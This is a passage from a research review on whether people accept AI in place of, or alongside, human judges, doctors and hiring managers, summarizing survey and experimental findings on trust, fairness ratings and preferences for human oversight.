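This gap is wider than the one for John's bail, perhaps because people are more cautious about their own lives, or because they tolerate an AI judge as fair without wanting to use it. The descriptions may also have contributed, since they favored the human. Participants learned that the human was "experienced", but only that the AI system had been in place for some time, whereas Chen and colleagues had presented both as highly competent.

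Yalcin and colleagues also varied the details of the divorce. Some participants read a simple version, in which the couple shared costs and property equally. Others read a version with technical complications, such as a mortgage, an inheritance and unequal shares of the property. A third group read a version with emotional complications, such as a partner's mental health problems. Participants thought the two complicated versions were equally complex.

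In both experiments, people trusted the AI less with the emotional case than with the simple one, while technical complications made no clear difference. In the larger experiment, trust in the human judge also fell for the emotional case, so the result does not show that people want a human specifically for emotional cases. Unlike trust in the AI, trust in the human fell for the technical case as well. The effect was small, and it did not extend to willingness to go to court, where the preference for a human was about equally strong in all three versions.

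People may also react differently to software that helps them settle a dispute than to software that decides it. Ayelet Sela questioned people who had taken part in online dispute resolution. According to Yalcin and colleagues' summary of her results, participants thought the procedure was fair when software acted as a mediator and unfair when it acted as an arbitrator. A mediator proposes terms that the parties can refuse, so they keep control of the result.

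### Human judges who use AI

Courts are more likely to have to decide how far a human judge may rely on AI than whether to replace the judge. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), more than 60 percent of the American federal judges who answered a survey in late 2025 had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. The researchers drew 502 judges at random, and only 112 replied. The margin of error would be about 9 points even if those who replied were typical, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The full survey report, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), describes judges as equally divided between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary.

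The public thinks somewhat less of judges who use AI. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,800 Black, Hispanic and White Americans, recruited online in equal numbers. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. The last condition comes close to an AI-only decision.

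On a five-point scale of procedural justice, judges who used only their expertise scored 3.44, those who also consulted AI scored 3.35, and those who relied entirely on AI scored 3.21. The differences are small partly because three of the scale's four items came from a general measure of attitudes to judges, with statements such as "Judges seldom consider the views of all sides". One short story can't change such attitudes much.

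Participants also picked words to describe what they had read, from a list that included "honesty", "procedure" and "biased". Each positive word added one point and each negative word subtracted one. A judge who relied on expertise alone scored 7.2, one who also consulted AI scored 5.6, and one who deferred entirely to AI scored 1.4. That last score was lower for sentencing (0.8) than for bail (2.1). This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people object more to AI in sentencing than in bail decisions, though the fairness and legitimacy scales showed no such difference.

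Biały and colleagues report that in a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 56 percent of Americans said using automated risk scores for people up for parole was unacceptable, while 42 percent found it acceptable. Many people therefore objected even to a tool that can inform a parole board while leaving it the final decision.

The stage at which a judge uses AI also matters. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 Lithuanians which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure a fair verdict. They asked the question separately for four stages of a case:

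1. Gathering information, such as legislation and similar cases.
2. Analyzing it and making predictions.
3. Choosing between possible rulings.
4. Carrying out the decision, for example by writing up the verdict.

For gathering information, 40 percent chose the middle level of automation, at which a computer collects and filters material and highlights what is relevant. Only 17 to 21 percent chose that level for each of the three later stages, and the most common choice there was a low level. For choosing a ruling, "low" means that the computer and the judge both rank the options and the judge's ranking prevails. Preferred automation was about half a level lower for each later stage than for the first, and the later stages did not differ clearly from one another. People seem to become more reluctant to automate when the work moves from finding material to interpreting it, well before the final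 ruling.

Barysė and Sarel recruited through legal news sites, Facebook groups and personal contacts, so their percentages can't be generalized to Lithuania as a whole. Their comparison of the four stages is more reliable, because the same people answered for all of them. Lawyers wanted even less automation than others in carrying out decisions, but this result is only borderline significant and comes from about 50 lawyers, who might have been drawing on their experience of courts or, as the researchers point out, protecting their income. Judges elsewhere may see it differently. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) mentions interviews with German judges who welcomed the automation of routine tasks such as issuing orders, but were more critical of software that calculates risk scores for individuals.

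It is unclear whether people object to AI advice in particular or to judges relying on any help. Fine and colleagues compared a judge who consulted AI with one who consulted nobody. In *The rule of law or the rule of robots?*, a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead compared a chatbot that does legal research for a judge with a human law clerk. Kenyans considered the AI clerk's influence on legal outcomes no less legitimate than the human clerk's, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*. Americans might also accept AI research if the alternative were a young clerk's memo instead of the judge's own expertise, but Kenya and the United States differ in too many ways for the two studies to settle this.

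In some settings, people even prefer a mix of human and algorithm to a human alone. Barysė and Sarel describe a vignette study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach about policing, school admissions and refugees. Participants rated purely algorithmic decisions the least fair and purely human ones somewhat unfair. They gave better ratings to procedures that combined automation with a large human role.

### People who expect bias from human judges

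In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that law might look more impartial if computers took over some of judges' work, since the public suspects that judges can't escape their prejudices. If he was right, the people who expect the most bias from human courts should be the most open to an AI judge. Black Americans are an obvious group to ask, because in Pew data that Fine and colleagues cite, 84 percent of Black adults said the justice system treats Black people less fairly than White people.

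According to Biały and colleagues, an American study by Kim and Peng (2024) found that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judicial decisions more than the majority did, although participants overall still preferred human judges.

Fine and colleagues similarly conclude in their abstract that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other groups did. Their detailed results are much less consistent. The table gives average procedural justice ratings out of 5, each from about 100 people.

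| Case and basis of the decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail, expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail, AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing, expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing, expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Sentencing, AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Of the three groups, Black participants gave the highest rating to a judge who relied entirely on AI for a sentence, but the lowest to one who did so for bail. Their ratings of a judge who combined expertise with AI hardly differed from the other groups' ratings. For both decisions, they rated a judge who relied on expertise alone higher than the other groups did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they generally distrusted human judges. They also rated that judge at least as highly as any judge who used AI for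 the same decision.

Participants' trust in AI was more closely related to how much they thought judges trusted it. For each extra point of trust they attributed to judges, White participants' own trust was 0.38 points higher and Black participants' was about 0.65 points higher. People may follow the judges' lead, or they may assume that judges share their opinion.

Yalcin and colleagues suggest that people might accept AI judges more readily in countries where confidence in the courts is low, but all their participants lived in the United States. A better test would ask people who have lost confidence in their own courts, and people who haven't, whether they would choose a human or an AI judge.

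## Would people accept an AI doctor?

Most people would accept AI that helps a doctor diagnose them, but few would accept an AI doctor that decides alone. An AI doctor might still be easier to accept than an AI judge, because patients can usually refuse a treatment and researchers can check a diagnosis against the facts more easily than a judge's sentence. Yet evidence that AI diagnoses more accurately than doctors do changes only some people's choices.

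### What Americans would let AI do

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked a probability sample of 3,488 American adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, respondents said whether they would let AI do it alone, let AI do it with a final review by a human, or want no AI at all (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

Using AI to translate for patients had the most support. Seventy-eight percent would accept it, 52 percent with human review and 26 percent without, while 12 percent wanted no AI. A solid majority would accept AI for scheduling, and more wanted human review than wanted AI to work alone. For prescription refills, acceptance ranged from 59 percent of people with lower incomes to 86 percent of those with higher incomes. About half or more would let AI analyze scans and explain lab results if a human reviewed its work. Support was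 lower for diagnosis, and few wanted AI to diagnose alone. Insurance claims had the least support. Forty-six percent wanted no AI, and 5 percent would let it decide alone.

Yam and colleagues attribute this order to the stakes, but the stakes can't be the whole explanation, because a mistranslated symptom can lead to the wrong treatment. People may also distinguish between passing on information, as a translator does, and deciding what happens to a patient.

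Sixty percent were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, 30 percent were comfortable and 10 percent were unsure. The question didn't include human review, which may be why discomfort was so common even though about half would accept AI for scans if a human checked the results. In Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026), women were more often uncomfortable than men (65 against 54 percent), and discomfort was most common among adults under 30 (68 percent). Unfamiliarity with computers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the discomfort.

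Fear of worse treatment doesn't fully explain the discomfort either. In the survey, 37 percent expected AI to lead to better health outcomes for patients, 36 percent expected worse ones, and 26 percent expected little difference. These shares have barely changed since 2022. Because 60 percent are uncomfortable and only 36 percent expect worse outcomes, at least 24 percent of adults are uncomfortable for some other reason. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a report by the news site Fingerlakes1.com, includes two possible reasons. Fifty-one percent expected AI to make health information less private, and 47 percent expected it to worsen relationships between patients and their doctors.

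The sample is better than most in this field, but the margin of error of 1.8 points doesn't cover any bias from nonresponse. According to Pasquini's *Methodology* (2026), 86 percent of the panel members Pew invited took part, but the response rate was 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting may not fully correct for that.

EBRI's *Nearly half of consumers trust AI as much as or more than their health care provider for health decisions* seems to contradict Pew's findings. It draws on a survey of 2,001 Americans in late 2025. The answer options referred to "AI/digital tools", which could include a fitness tracker or an insurer's app, and the sample left out people over 64 and everyone without private insurance. Someone can also trust a tool for information without wanting it to make the diagnosis. Health insurers were among the survey's sponsors.

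### Being told, and having a say

Americans want to know when employers, companies and schools use AI, with almost no difference between these settings. In medicine, whether they want to know depends more on the task. Pew Research Center (2026) asked half of its June sample whether a healthcare provider should tell them when AI does each of six tasks.

| Task | Want to be told |
|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81% |
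| Analyze medical scans | 81% |
| Explain lab results | 80% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% |

People care less about being told when AI does office work than when it makes medical judgments, and they are also more willing to let it do the office work. Scans are an exception, because more people would accept AI for reading an X-ray than for making a diagnosis, but just as many want to be told about it. Many patients may find AI scan reading acceptable but still want to know when it is used.

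Patients can know about AI in their care without having any control over it. Fifty-four percent thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor uses AI in their care, and 63 percent wanted more say. In Sacred Heart University's *SHU 2025 Health Care AI Poll*, 83 percent agreed that patients should be able to opt out of AI-driven care. Many of them would presumably never opt out, since far fewer than 83 percent reject AI for any of the tasks Pew asked about.

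### Hospital patients in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals, conducted between February and November 2023. People who answer a poll at home, by contrast, may be healthy. The survey asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate. The table also separates results for wealthier countries (the Global North) from those for mostly poorer ones (the Global South).

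| Who should make the diagnosis | All | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Both, and physicians decide | 72.9% | 75.3% | 68.6% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Both, and AI decides | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Almost 80 percent of patients gave physicians the final say, and 7 percent gave it to AI. The two were equally accurate in the question, so this preference shows algorithm aversion. The aversion was mild, since only one patient in fifteen wanted to exclude AI. Sixty-eight percent felt positive about AI giving physicians a second opinion.

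In the Global South, 11 percent of patients would give AI the final decision, compared with 4.5 percent in the Global North. The patients in the Global South were also younger, with a median age of 39 rather than 54, so the gap may not be due to where they live.

Patients also had to choose between a highly accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning was impossible to follow. Seventy percent chose the one they could follow. The question didn't include the size of the difference in accuracy, and a patient who accepts one extra error in a thousand diagnoses might not accept one in twenty.

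These percentages describe only the patients who filled in the questionnaire, not their countries' populations. Staff handed it out or displayed it in waiting rooms, half the answers came from radiology departments, and answers differed considerably between hospitals. Seventy-two percent rated their knowledge of AI as little or none. The survey took place three years ago, when medical AI was much weaker.

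The main result also holds in smaller studies of people with cancer. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* covers nine studies in which patients gave their views on AI alone, a physician alone or both together, and most preferred both. In one study, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a physician alone or AI alone.

### Uniqueness neglect

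One explanation for the reluctance is that people think a machine will overlook what is special about them. In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge named this belief uniqueness neglect. Suppose a woman thinks her headaches are unlike other people's. She expects a program to treat her as an average patient and a doctor to notice the difference. Learning that the program is right in nine cases out of ten may not reassure her, because she thinks it would get her case wrong.

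In one experiment, each student was offered a diagnosis from either a doctor or a computer and heard about only that option. Forty percent accepted the doctor's offer and 26 percent accepted the computer's, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Dividing the odds of accepting the doctor (40 to 60) by the odds of accepting the computer (26 to 74) gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. Most students turned down the doctor too, so the gap might have been different if they had chosen between the two.

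*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) summarizes other experiments in the series, in which people would pay significantly more for a human provider and thought AI was less able to account for a patient's unique characteristics. The more unique people considered themselves, the less they wanted AI to diagnose them. This pattern supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who feel unusual may differ in other ways that also affect their opinion of AI.

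Later evidence is mixed. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, a survey of two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that about one person in ten would use an AI physician instead of a human one. Mistrusting human physicians and thinking that they neglect one's uniqueness both helped predict who would, but believing that AI neglects uniqueness did not. The pandemic may have made the result unusual, since people worried about a common infection have less reason to think their case is special.

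Robertson and colleagues tested whether personalization makes people more willing to choose an AI doctor. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 American adults to imagine that their family doctor suspected either leukemia or sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Participants chose between a specialist and a clinic where a machine does the whole analysis. Some read that the AI would use 36 measurements specific to them to create a personalized treatment plan. If people resisted AI mainly because they thought it would overlook what is unique about them (uniqueness neglect), this should have made the AI clinic more attractive, but it had no significant effect.

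Some participants read that a trained counselor at the AI clinic would interview them for 45 minutes about their lifestyle, values and goals. This addition did raise the odds of choosing the clinic, by 27 percent. The counselor was a person, so participants may have valued the human contact rather than any improvement in the AI.

The idea seems to extend beyond medicine. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* reports that people underestimate how many others share their moral profile and expect AI to be less accurate about unusual profiles. If patients make the same mistake about their bodies, many who think they are exceptions are ordinary cases, and an AI's average accuracy is a fair guide to how accurate it would be for them.

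### Do people know how well AI diagnoses?

In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system was right in 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

The surveys in this section predate that result, and the public expected much less of AI, though most of the questions measure people's expectations and not whether they have heard of particular studies. In an older poll of 3,317 American adults, only 22 percent expected AI to be better than medical professionals at diagnosis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where Americans want and don't want AI in healthcare*. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 47 percent thought a computer can't compete with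 a specialist doctor, and 27 percent disagreed. The 47 percent may be right, since Microsoft compared its system with generalists.

The radiology survey also suggests that concern about errors is only part of why people distrust AI. Only 29 percent expected AI to make more errors than doctors, but 50 percent thought you can't trust a computer to make medical decisions. Seventy-one percent wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 93 percent considered it important to be treated as a person.

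### Telling patients that AI is more accurate

Robertson and colleagues also tested whether information about accuracy changes people's choices. In some versions of the story, the family doctor says scientific studies have proven the AI system more accurate than specialist physicians. In the others, the doctor doesn't compare the two.

A one-sentence explanation from their own doctor that the AI was better raised the odds of people choosing the AI clinic by 48 percent. If half of a group would choose AI without hearing the explanation, about 60 percent would choose it after hearing it. That is a substantial change for one sentence, but about 40 percent would still choose the specialist. A recommendation had a smaller effect, raising the odds by 25 percent when the doctor mentioned recommending the AI clinic to all patients and said that appointments there were available.

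Overall, 47 percent chose the AI clinic, after weighting to match the US population. This looks far more favorable to AI than the results from Pew or the hospital patients, but many participants read at least one favorable addition to the story, and everyone read that the AI becomes more accurate with each case. The family doctor also remained involved. In half the versions, the doctor promised to explain the result and incorporate it into a final opinion, so some participants who chose the AI clinic were still choosing to have a human make the final decision.

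It made no significant difference whether the suspected disease was leukemia or sleep apnea. But when Busch and colleagues asked the hospital patients directly about severity, 28 percent said they would accept AI only for minor illnesses such as colds, while 34 percent would accept it even for severe ones such as cancer. People may believe that severity should matter but give it little weight when judging a particular case. Similarly, raising the stakes in the experiment on AI courts had no clear effect on the fairness gap.

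Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 24 patients in Arizona and described a laboratory whose AI was more accurate than an oncologist. Most patients still preferred to see only the oncologist. Several thought the AI could fail because they had seen other technology fail. Telling people that AI is accurate may have little effect if they don't believe it.

*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes another experiment, in which Juravle and colleagues described a first and a second diagnosis, each from a human or an AI doctor. Participants trusted the human doctors more, and learning that the AI had outperformed the human barely changed their trust in the AI. Trust in the diagnosis rose when a human confirmed an AI's diagnosis, but hardly changed when an AI confirmed a human's. Patients may therefore give an AI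 second opinion little weight even if they like the idea, as most of those in the hospital survey did.

The two experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Juravle and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the doctors, while Robertson and colleagues made them choose one. A patient who still trusts a human more might choose the AI because her own doctor cites good evidence for it. Who provides the information may also matter, since most of the patients interviewed in Arizona would rely heavily on their physician when deciding whether to use AI.

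Reassuring participants about bias was less effective than reassuring them about accuracy. Telling them that the AI, unlike some human physicians, was free of racial or financial bias had no significant effect. Black participants' odds of choosing the AI clinic were 27 percent lower than White participants', while Native Americans' were 37 percent higher. As with judges, belonging to a group with reason to expect human bias doesn't reliably make someone prefer a machine. Rojahn and colleagues likewise found, in a sample of only 203 people, that Americans strongly preferred humans to make medical decisions even though they believed humans were more likely to make culturally biased ones.

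### Treatment, triage, therapy and insurance

Most of the experiments are about diagnosis, which later tests can confirm. Treatment decisions also depend on how much risk a patient will take and which side effects she can live with. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 63 percent said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines, according to Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026). People express a weaker preference for having humans read scans. It is unclear from the survey's wording whether respondents would let a doctor consult AI about the dose. Participants in Juravle and colleagues' experiment also thought they would be more likely to follow a treatment if a human recommended it. But Robertson and colleagues cite research in which patients seemed to follow an algorithm's advice better.

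There is much less evidence on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The closest result comes from the Rutgers survey, where respondents were reluctant to involve AI in deciding who gets priority for a medical procedure. Patients compete for priority, so a more accurate system could still leave a particular patient worse off. Rojahn and colleagues mention another objection, that relatives of someone who dies may want the person responsible to feel regret. People seem more comfortable using AI to judge how urgently they need care themselves. According to Pew, roughly 15 percent of American adults already ask chatbots whether to see a doctor.

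People resist AI most clearly in therapy. In an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, covered by IT-Online, 65 percent said they would want AI used to screen them for skin cancer, but 79 percent said they would not want a chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. Respondents to the 2026 survey were asked whether chatbots help or hurt the people who turn to them.

| Support for | Help more than hurt | Hurt more than help | Not sure |
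|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% |

About three in ten people were unsure, so opinion is less settled than for insurance claims. The question also covers people who chat with an AI because they have nobody else to talk to, which is different from replacing a therapist. Still, the low figures match the reluctance about emotional support that Wheeler and colleagues found among frequent AI users.

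Insurance decisions differ from the others because the insurer can save money by refusing care. At least half of the Pew respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25 percent for doctors. Some people who oppose AI in claims decisions therefore probably object to giving insurers another tool. A human reviewer might not reassure them much, because the reviewer would also work for the insurer.

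## Would people accept an AI hiring manager?

Americans become less comfortable with employers using AI as the hiring process goes on. Nearly a third accept software that finds candidates, but only about one in twenty accept software that decides whom to hire. In the Rutgers survey, people were more willing to let AI assist with hiring than with parole, but the survey treated hiring as a single decision.

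### From finding candidates to the final decision

In December 2025 the survey company SurveyMonkey asked 2,901 American adults which uses of AI in recruitment they were comfortable with.

| What the company uses AI for | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Identifying potential candidates | 31% |
| Analyzing and screening résumés | 26% |
| Contacting potential candidates | 26% |
| Screening out applicants in the initial stages | 24% |
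| Running skills tests | 22% |
| Analyzing how applicants performed in interviews | 13% |
| Conducting interviews | 6% |
| Making the final decision to hire or reject | 5% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents were uncomfortable with any use of AI in recruitment. Most of the others must accept some uses, but they disagree about which ones, since even the most popular use appeals to less than a third.

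People's comfort with AI drops most sharply at the interview stage. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, points out that applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it gives them an opportunity to perform and treats them with respect. Applicants look for both mainly in the interview.

The difference between early screening (24 percent) and the final decision (5 percent) is harder to justify. An applicant whom software screens out at the start doesn't get the job, perhaps without anyone reading the application, so for that applicant the decision is made by AI alone. People may assume that early screening removes only clearly unqualified applicants, or that somebody checks the rejections. But an employer could promise that a human will make the final decision, as most people want, and still have AI reject most of the applicants.

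When SurveyMonkey asked whom people would trust with the hiring process as a whole, 48 percent chose a human who uses some AI, 39 percent chose only a human, and 9 percent would mostly trust AI. Seventy-four percent trusted a human recruiter to assess applicants fairly, while 25 percent trusted AI to do so. Current job seekers seem no more trusting of AI. The consultancy Gartner (2025) found that 26 percent trust it to evaluate them fairly. Yet 61 percent of SurveyMonkey's respondents would use AI when applying for a job, so many people accept AI in hiring when they are the ones using it.

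SurveyMonkey's sample is opt-in, but an older probability sample shows the same drop in support. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults from December 2022. Twenty-eight percent favored letting AI review job applications and 41 percent opposed it. Seven percent favored letting AI make the final hiring decision and 71 percent opposed it.

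Many people had no opinion on AI reviewing job applications, especially those who had heard nothing about AI in hiring. Of that group, 21 percent favored AI reviews, 41 percent opposed them and 37 percent were unsure. The few who had heard a lot were more likely to favor AI reviews (43 percent) but no less likely to oppose them (44 percent).

Sixty-six percent would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, while only 41 percent opposed AI reviews. Some people may tolerate the practice in general but want to avoid it themselves. The question also didn't mention the pay or whether they had another offer, so respondents didn't have to weigh their objection against either.

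### Firing, promotion and monitoring

Rainie and colleagues also asked about AI in the management of people who already have a job.

| What the employer uses AI for | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording attendance by face recognition | 45% | 35% |
| Monitoring driving on company trips | 43% | 34% |
| Analyzing how retail workers deal with customers | 34% | 37% |
| Evaluating how well people do their jobs | 31% | 39% |
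| Tracking breaks by face recognition | 25% | 52% |
| Informing decisions on promotion | 22% | 47% |
| Informing decisions on firing | 14% | 55% |
| Analyzing workers' facial expressions | 9% | 70% |

The questions on promotion and firing were about employers using AI's analysis of a worker's performance when deciding, so a manager could still have the last word. Most people opposed even this use of AI for firing. The results for firing and hiring are difficult to compare because, in the question about final hiring decisions, the AI made the decision.

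Respondents opposed AI that reads facial expressions about as strongly as AI that chooses whom to hire, although reading an expression is not itself a decision. Most expected AI monitoring to make workers feel inappropriately watched (81 percent) and face recognition to lead to misread expressions (73 percent). People seem to object separately to surveillance, and having a human make the final decision would not address that objection. They may make an exception for monitoring drivers because a bad driver endangers others. These answers are four years old, and most respondents had heard nothing about AI in hiring or evaluation.

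### Being reduced to a number

People are more likely to trust AI to treat applicants consistently than to recognize unconventional potential. In the Pew survey, 47 percent thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15 percent thought it would be worse. Only 17 percent thought it would be better at seeing potential in someone who doesn't quite fit the job description, while 44 percent thought it would be worse. Opinion was about evenly divided on whether it could identify well-qualified applicants.

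Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, found a similar division in a vignette experiment. In September 2016, 228 Americans recruited online each read about one of four workplace decisions, made either by a manager or by an algorithm without human intervention. Lee considered two of the decisions to require mechanical skills (assigning factory maintenance work and scheduling coffee shop shifts) and two to require human skills (choosing applicants for final interviews and evaluating a call center worker from recorded calls). The ratings run from 1 to 7.

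| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating a worker | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Lee had predicted that people would think an algorithm fairer than a manager at choosing applicants and evaluating workers, because those tasks leave more room for a manager's biases. Instead, participants thought the algorithm less fair. Most assumed that a manager was qualified because he held the position, but they did not assume the same of the algorithm. One feared that an applicant "could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases". This objection is about performance, and a system that understands a whole résumé may already meet it. Another thought that an applicant "shouldn't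 be judged by science or mathematics", an objection that better software would not resolve.

The versions averaged fewer than 30 readers each, but the gaps for choosing applicants and evaluating workers are too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the type of skill explains these gaps, because Lee used only two stories for each type.

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) examined the complaint in five experiments in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. They propose that people expect an algorithm to turn a worker's qualities into numbers and judge those numbers out of context.

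In the first experiment, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either the division managers or an algorithm selected the workers. On average, participants rated the fairness of the managers' selection at 4.92 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.21. A randomly chosen rating of the managers would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the algorithm about 64% of the time. The gap did not clearly differ between promotions and layoffs.

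Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0). They expected it to give the same attention as the managers did to profitability, hours and client billing, but less to leadership, attitude and potential. This last belief was associated with the lower fairness ratings, so giving the software more data about each worker might not make it seem fairer.

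In the second experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human resources team or an algorithm made the decisions, based on either measurable factors, such as hours worked, or personal qualities, such as leadership. Employees rated the team at 3.52 for fairness and the algorithm at 3.35. The choice of factors made slightly more difference, with ratings of 3.58 for personal qualities and 3.30 for measurable factors. Part of the objection to algorithms is therefore an objection to being judged by numbers, which people also dislike when human managers do it. But employees still rated an algorithm that considered personal qualities as less fair than a team that did.

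The gap of 0.17 points between the team and the algorithm is far smaller than those in Lee's experiment. These employees had more reason than online volunteers to take the question seriously, since they knew changes to personnel practices were coming. On average, they rated both the team and the algorithm below the midpoint of the scale, so they may have disliked the new process whoever ran it. Only about 16 percent of the staff contacted took part.

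Telling applicants more about the process doesn't necessarily make an algorithm seem fairer. In another experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that could lead to real job opportunities. Those who knew little about the evaluation thought a human and an algorithm about equally fair. Learning what the evaluator would look for, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice, made the human seem fairer but not the algorithm. In the experiments on AI courts, an understandable decision did make the algorithm seem fairer, perhaps because it showed how much each factor had counted, whereas the students learned little more than which factors mattered.

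Newman and colleagues also varied how much control people kept. They told 189 participants how a company had set its annual bonuses:

1. An algorithm set them.
2. An algorithm set them, and the human resources team could adjust its figures by up to 10 percent.
3. The team set them and could consult an algorithm.
4. The team set them without an algorithm.

Participants rated the bonuses about half a standard deviation less fair when the algorithm set them than when the team did. The researchers conclude that being able to adjust an algorithm's decision slightly does not make it seem fair, while a team can consult an algorithm without seeming much less fair. Each version had fewer than 50 readers, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from allowing adjustments. Still, if managers can change an algorithm's figures only slightly, their employees have good reason to think that the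 algorithm is deciding.

### Applicants who expect prejudice from people

A person who expects a recruiter to reject her because of her race might prefer an algorithm, even one that doesn't treat her as an individual. In Pew's survey, 79 percent of respondents considered racial or ethnic bias in hiring a problem. Among them, 53 percent thought that more use of AI would reduce it and 13 percent thought it would make it worse. About 42 percent of all adults therefore considered bias a problem and thought AI would reduce it. Only 7 percent favored letting AI make the final hiring decision, so at least a third of adults expected AI to reduce bias but did not favor letting it decide.

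Black Americans were less likely than White Americans to oppose AI-only hiring decisions (59 percent compared with 75 percent), and more than twice as likely to call racial bias in hiring a major problem. Most of the difference in opposition came from people who were unsure, since only 10 percent of Black adults and 5 percent of White adults were in favor. Among those who saw bias as a problem, Black adults were about twice as likely as others to think AI would make it worse. In the experiments by Newman and colleagues, the algorithm's disadvantage did not depend on participants' ethnicity or gender.

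The preference for a human may be stronger when nobody mentions human bias. In experiments on allocating scarce resources, people thought AI was more impartial but still preferred a human to decide. When researchers drew attention to possible human biases, they preferred AI.

Employers can't rely on this effect if applicants doubt that the software is impartial. *AI hiring why transparency matters more than ever*, from the human resources association SHRM, describes an experiment by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy in which 246 working-age Americans completed an online job application and were then accepted or rejected. Participants were generally skeptical of claims that AI can sort applications without bias. They were more willing to accept a decision from a supposedly unbiased hiring manager, including one who used an algorithm.

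### A choice of interviewer

Few people have had to choose between a human and an AI when a job depended on it. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, it received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs that paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two.

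The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

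| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews led to 12 percent more offers, or about 10 extra offers per 1,000 applications. They also led to 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent more people still employed after a month. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. When the company's recruiters were asked to predict the AI's effect on retention, 48 percent expected a lower rate and 13 percent a higher one. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to it after the study.

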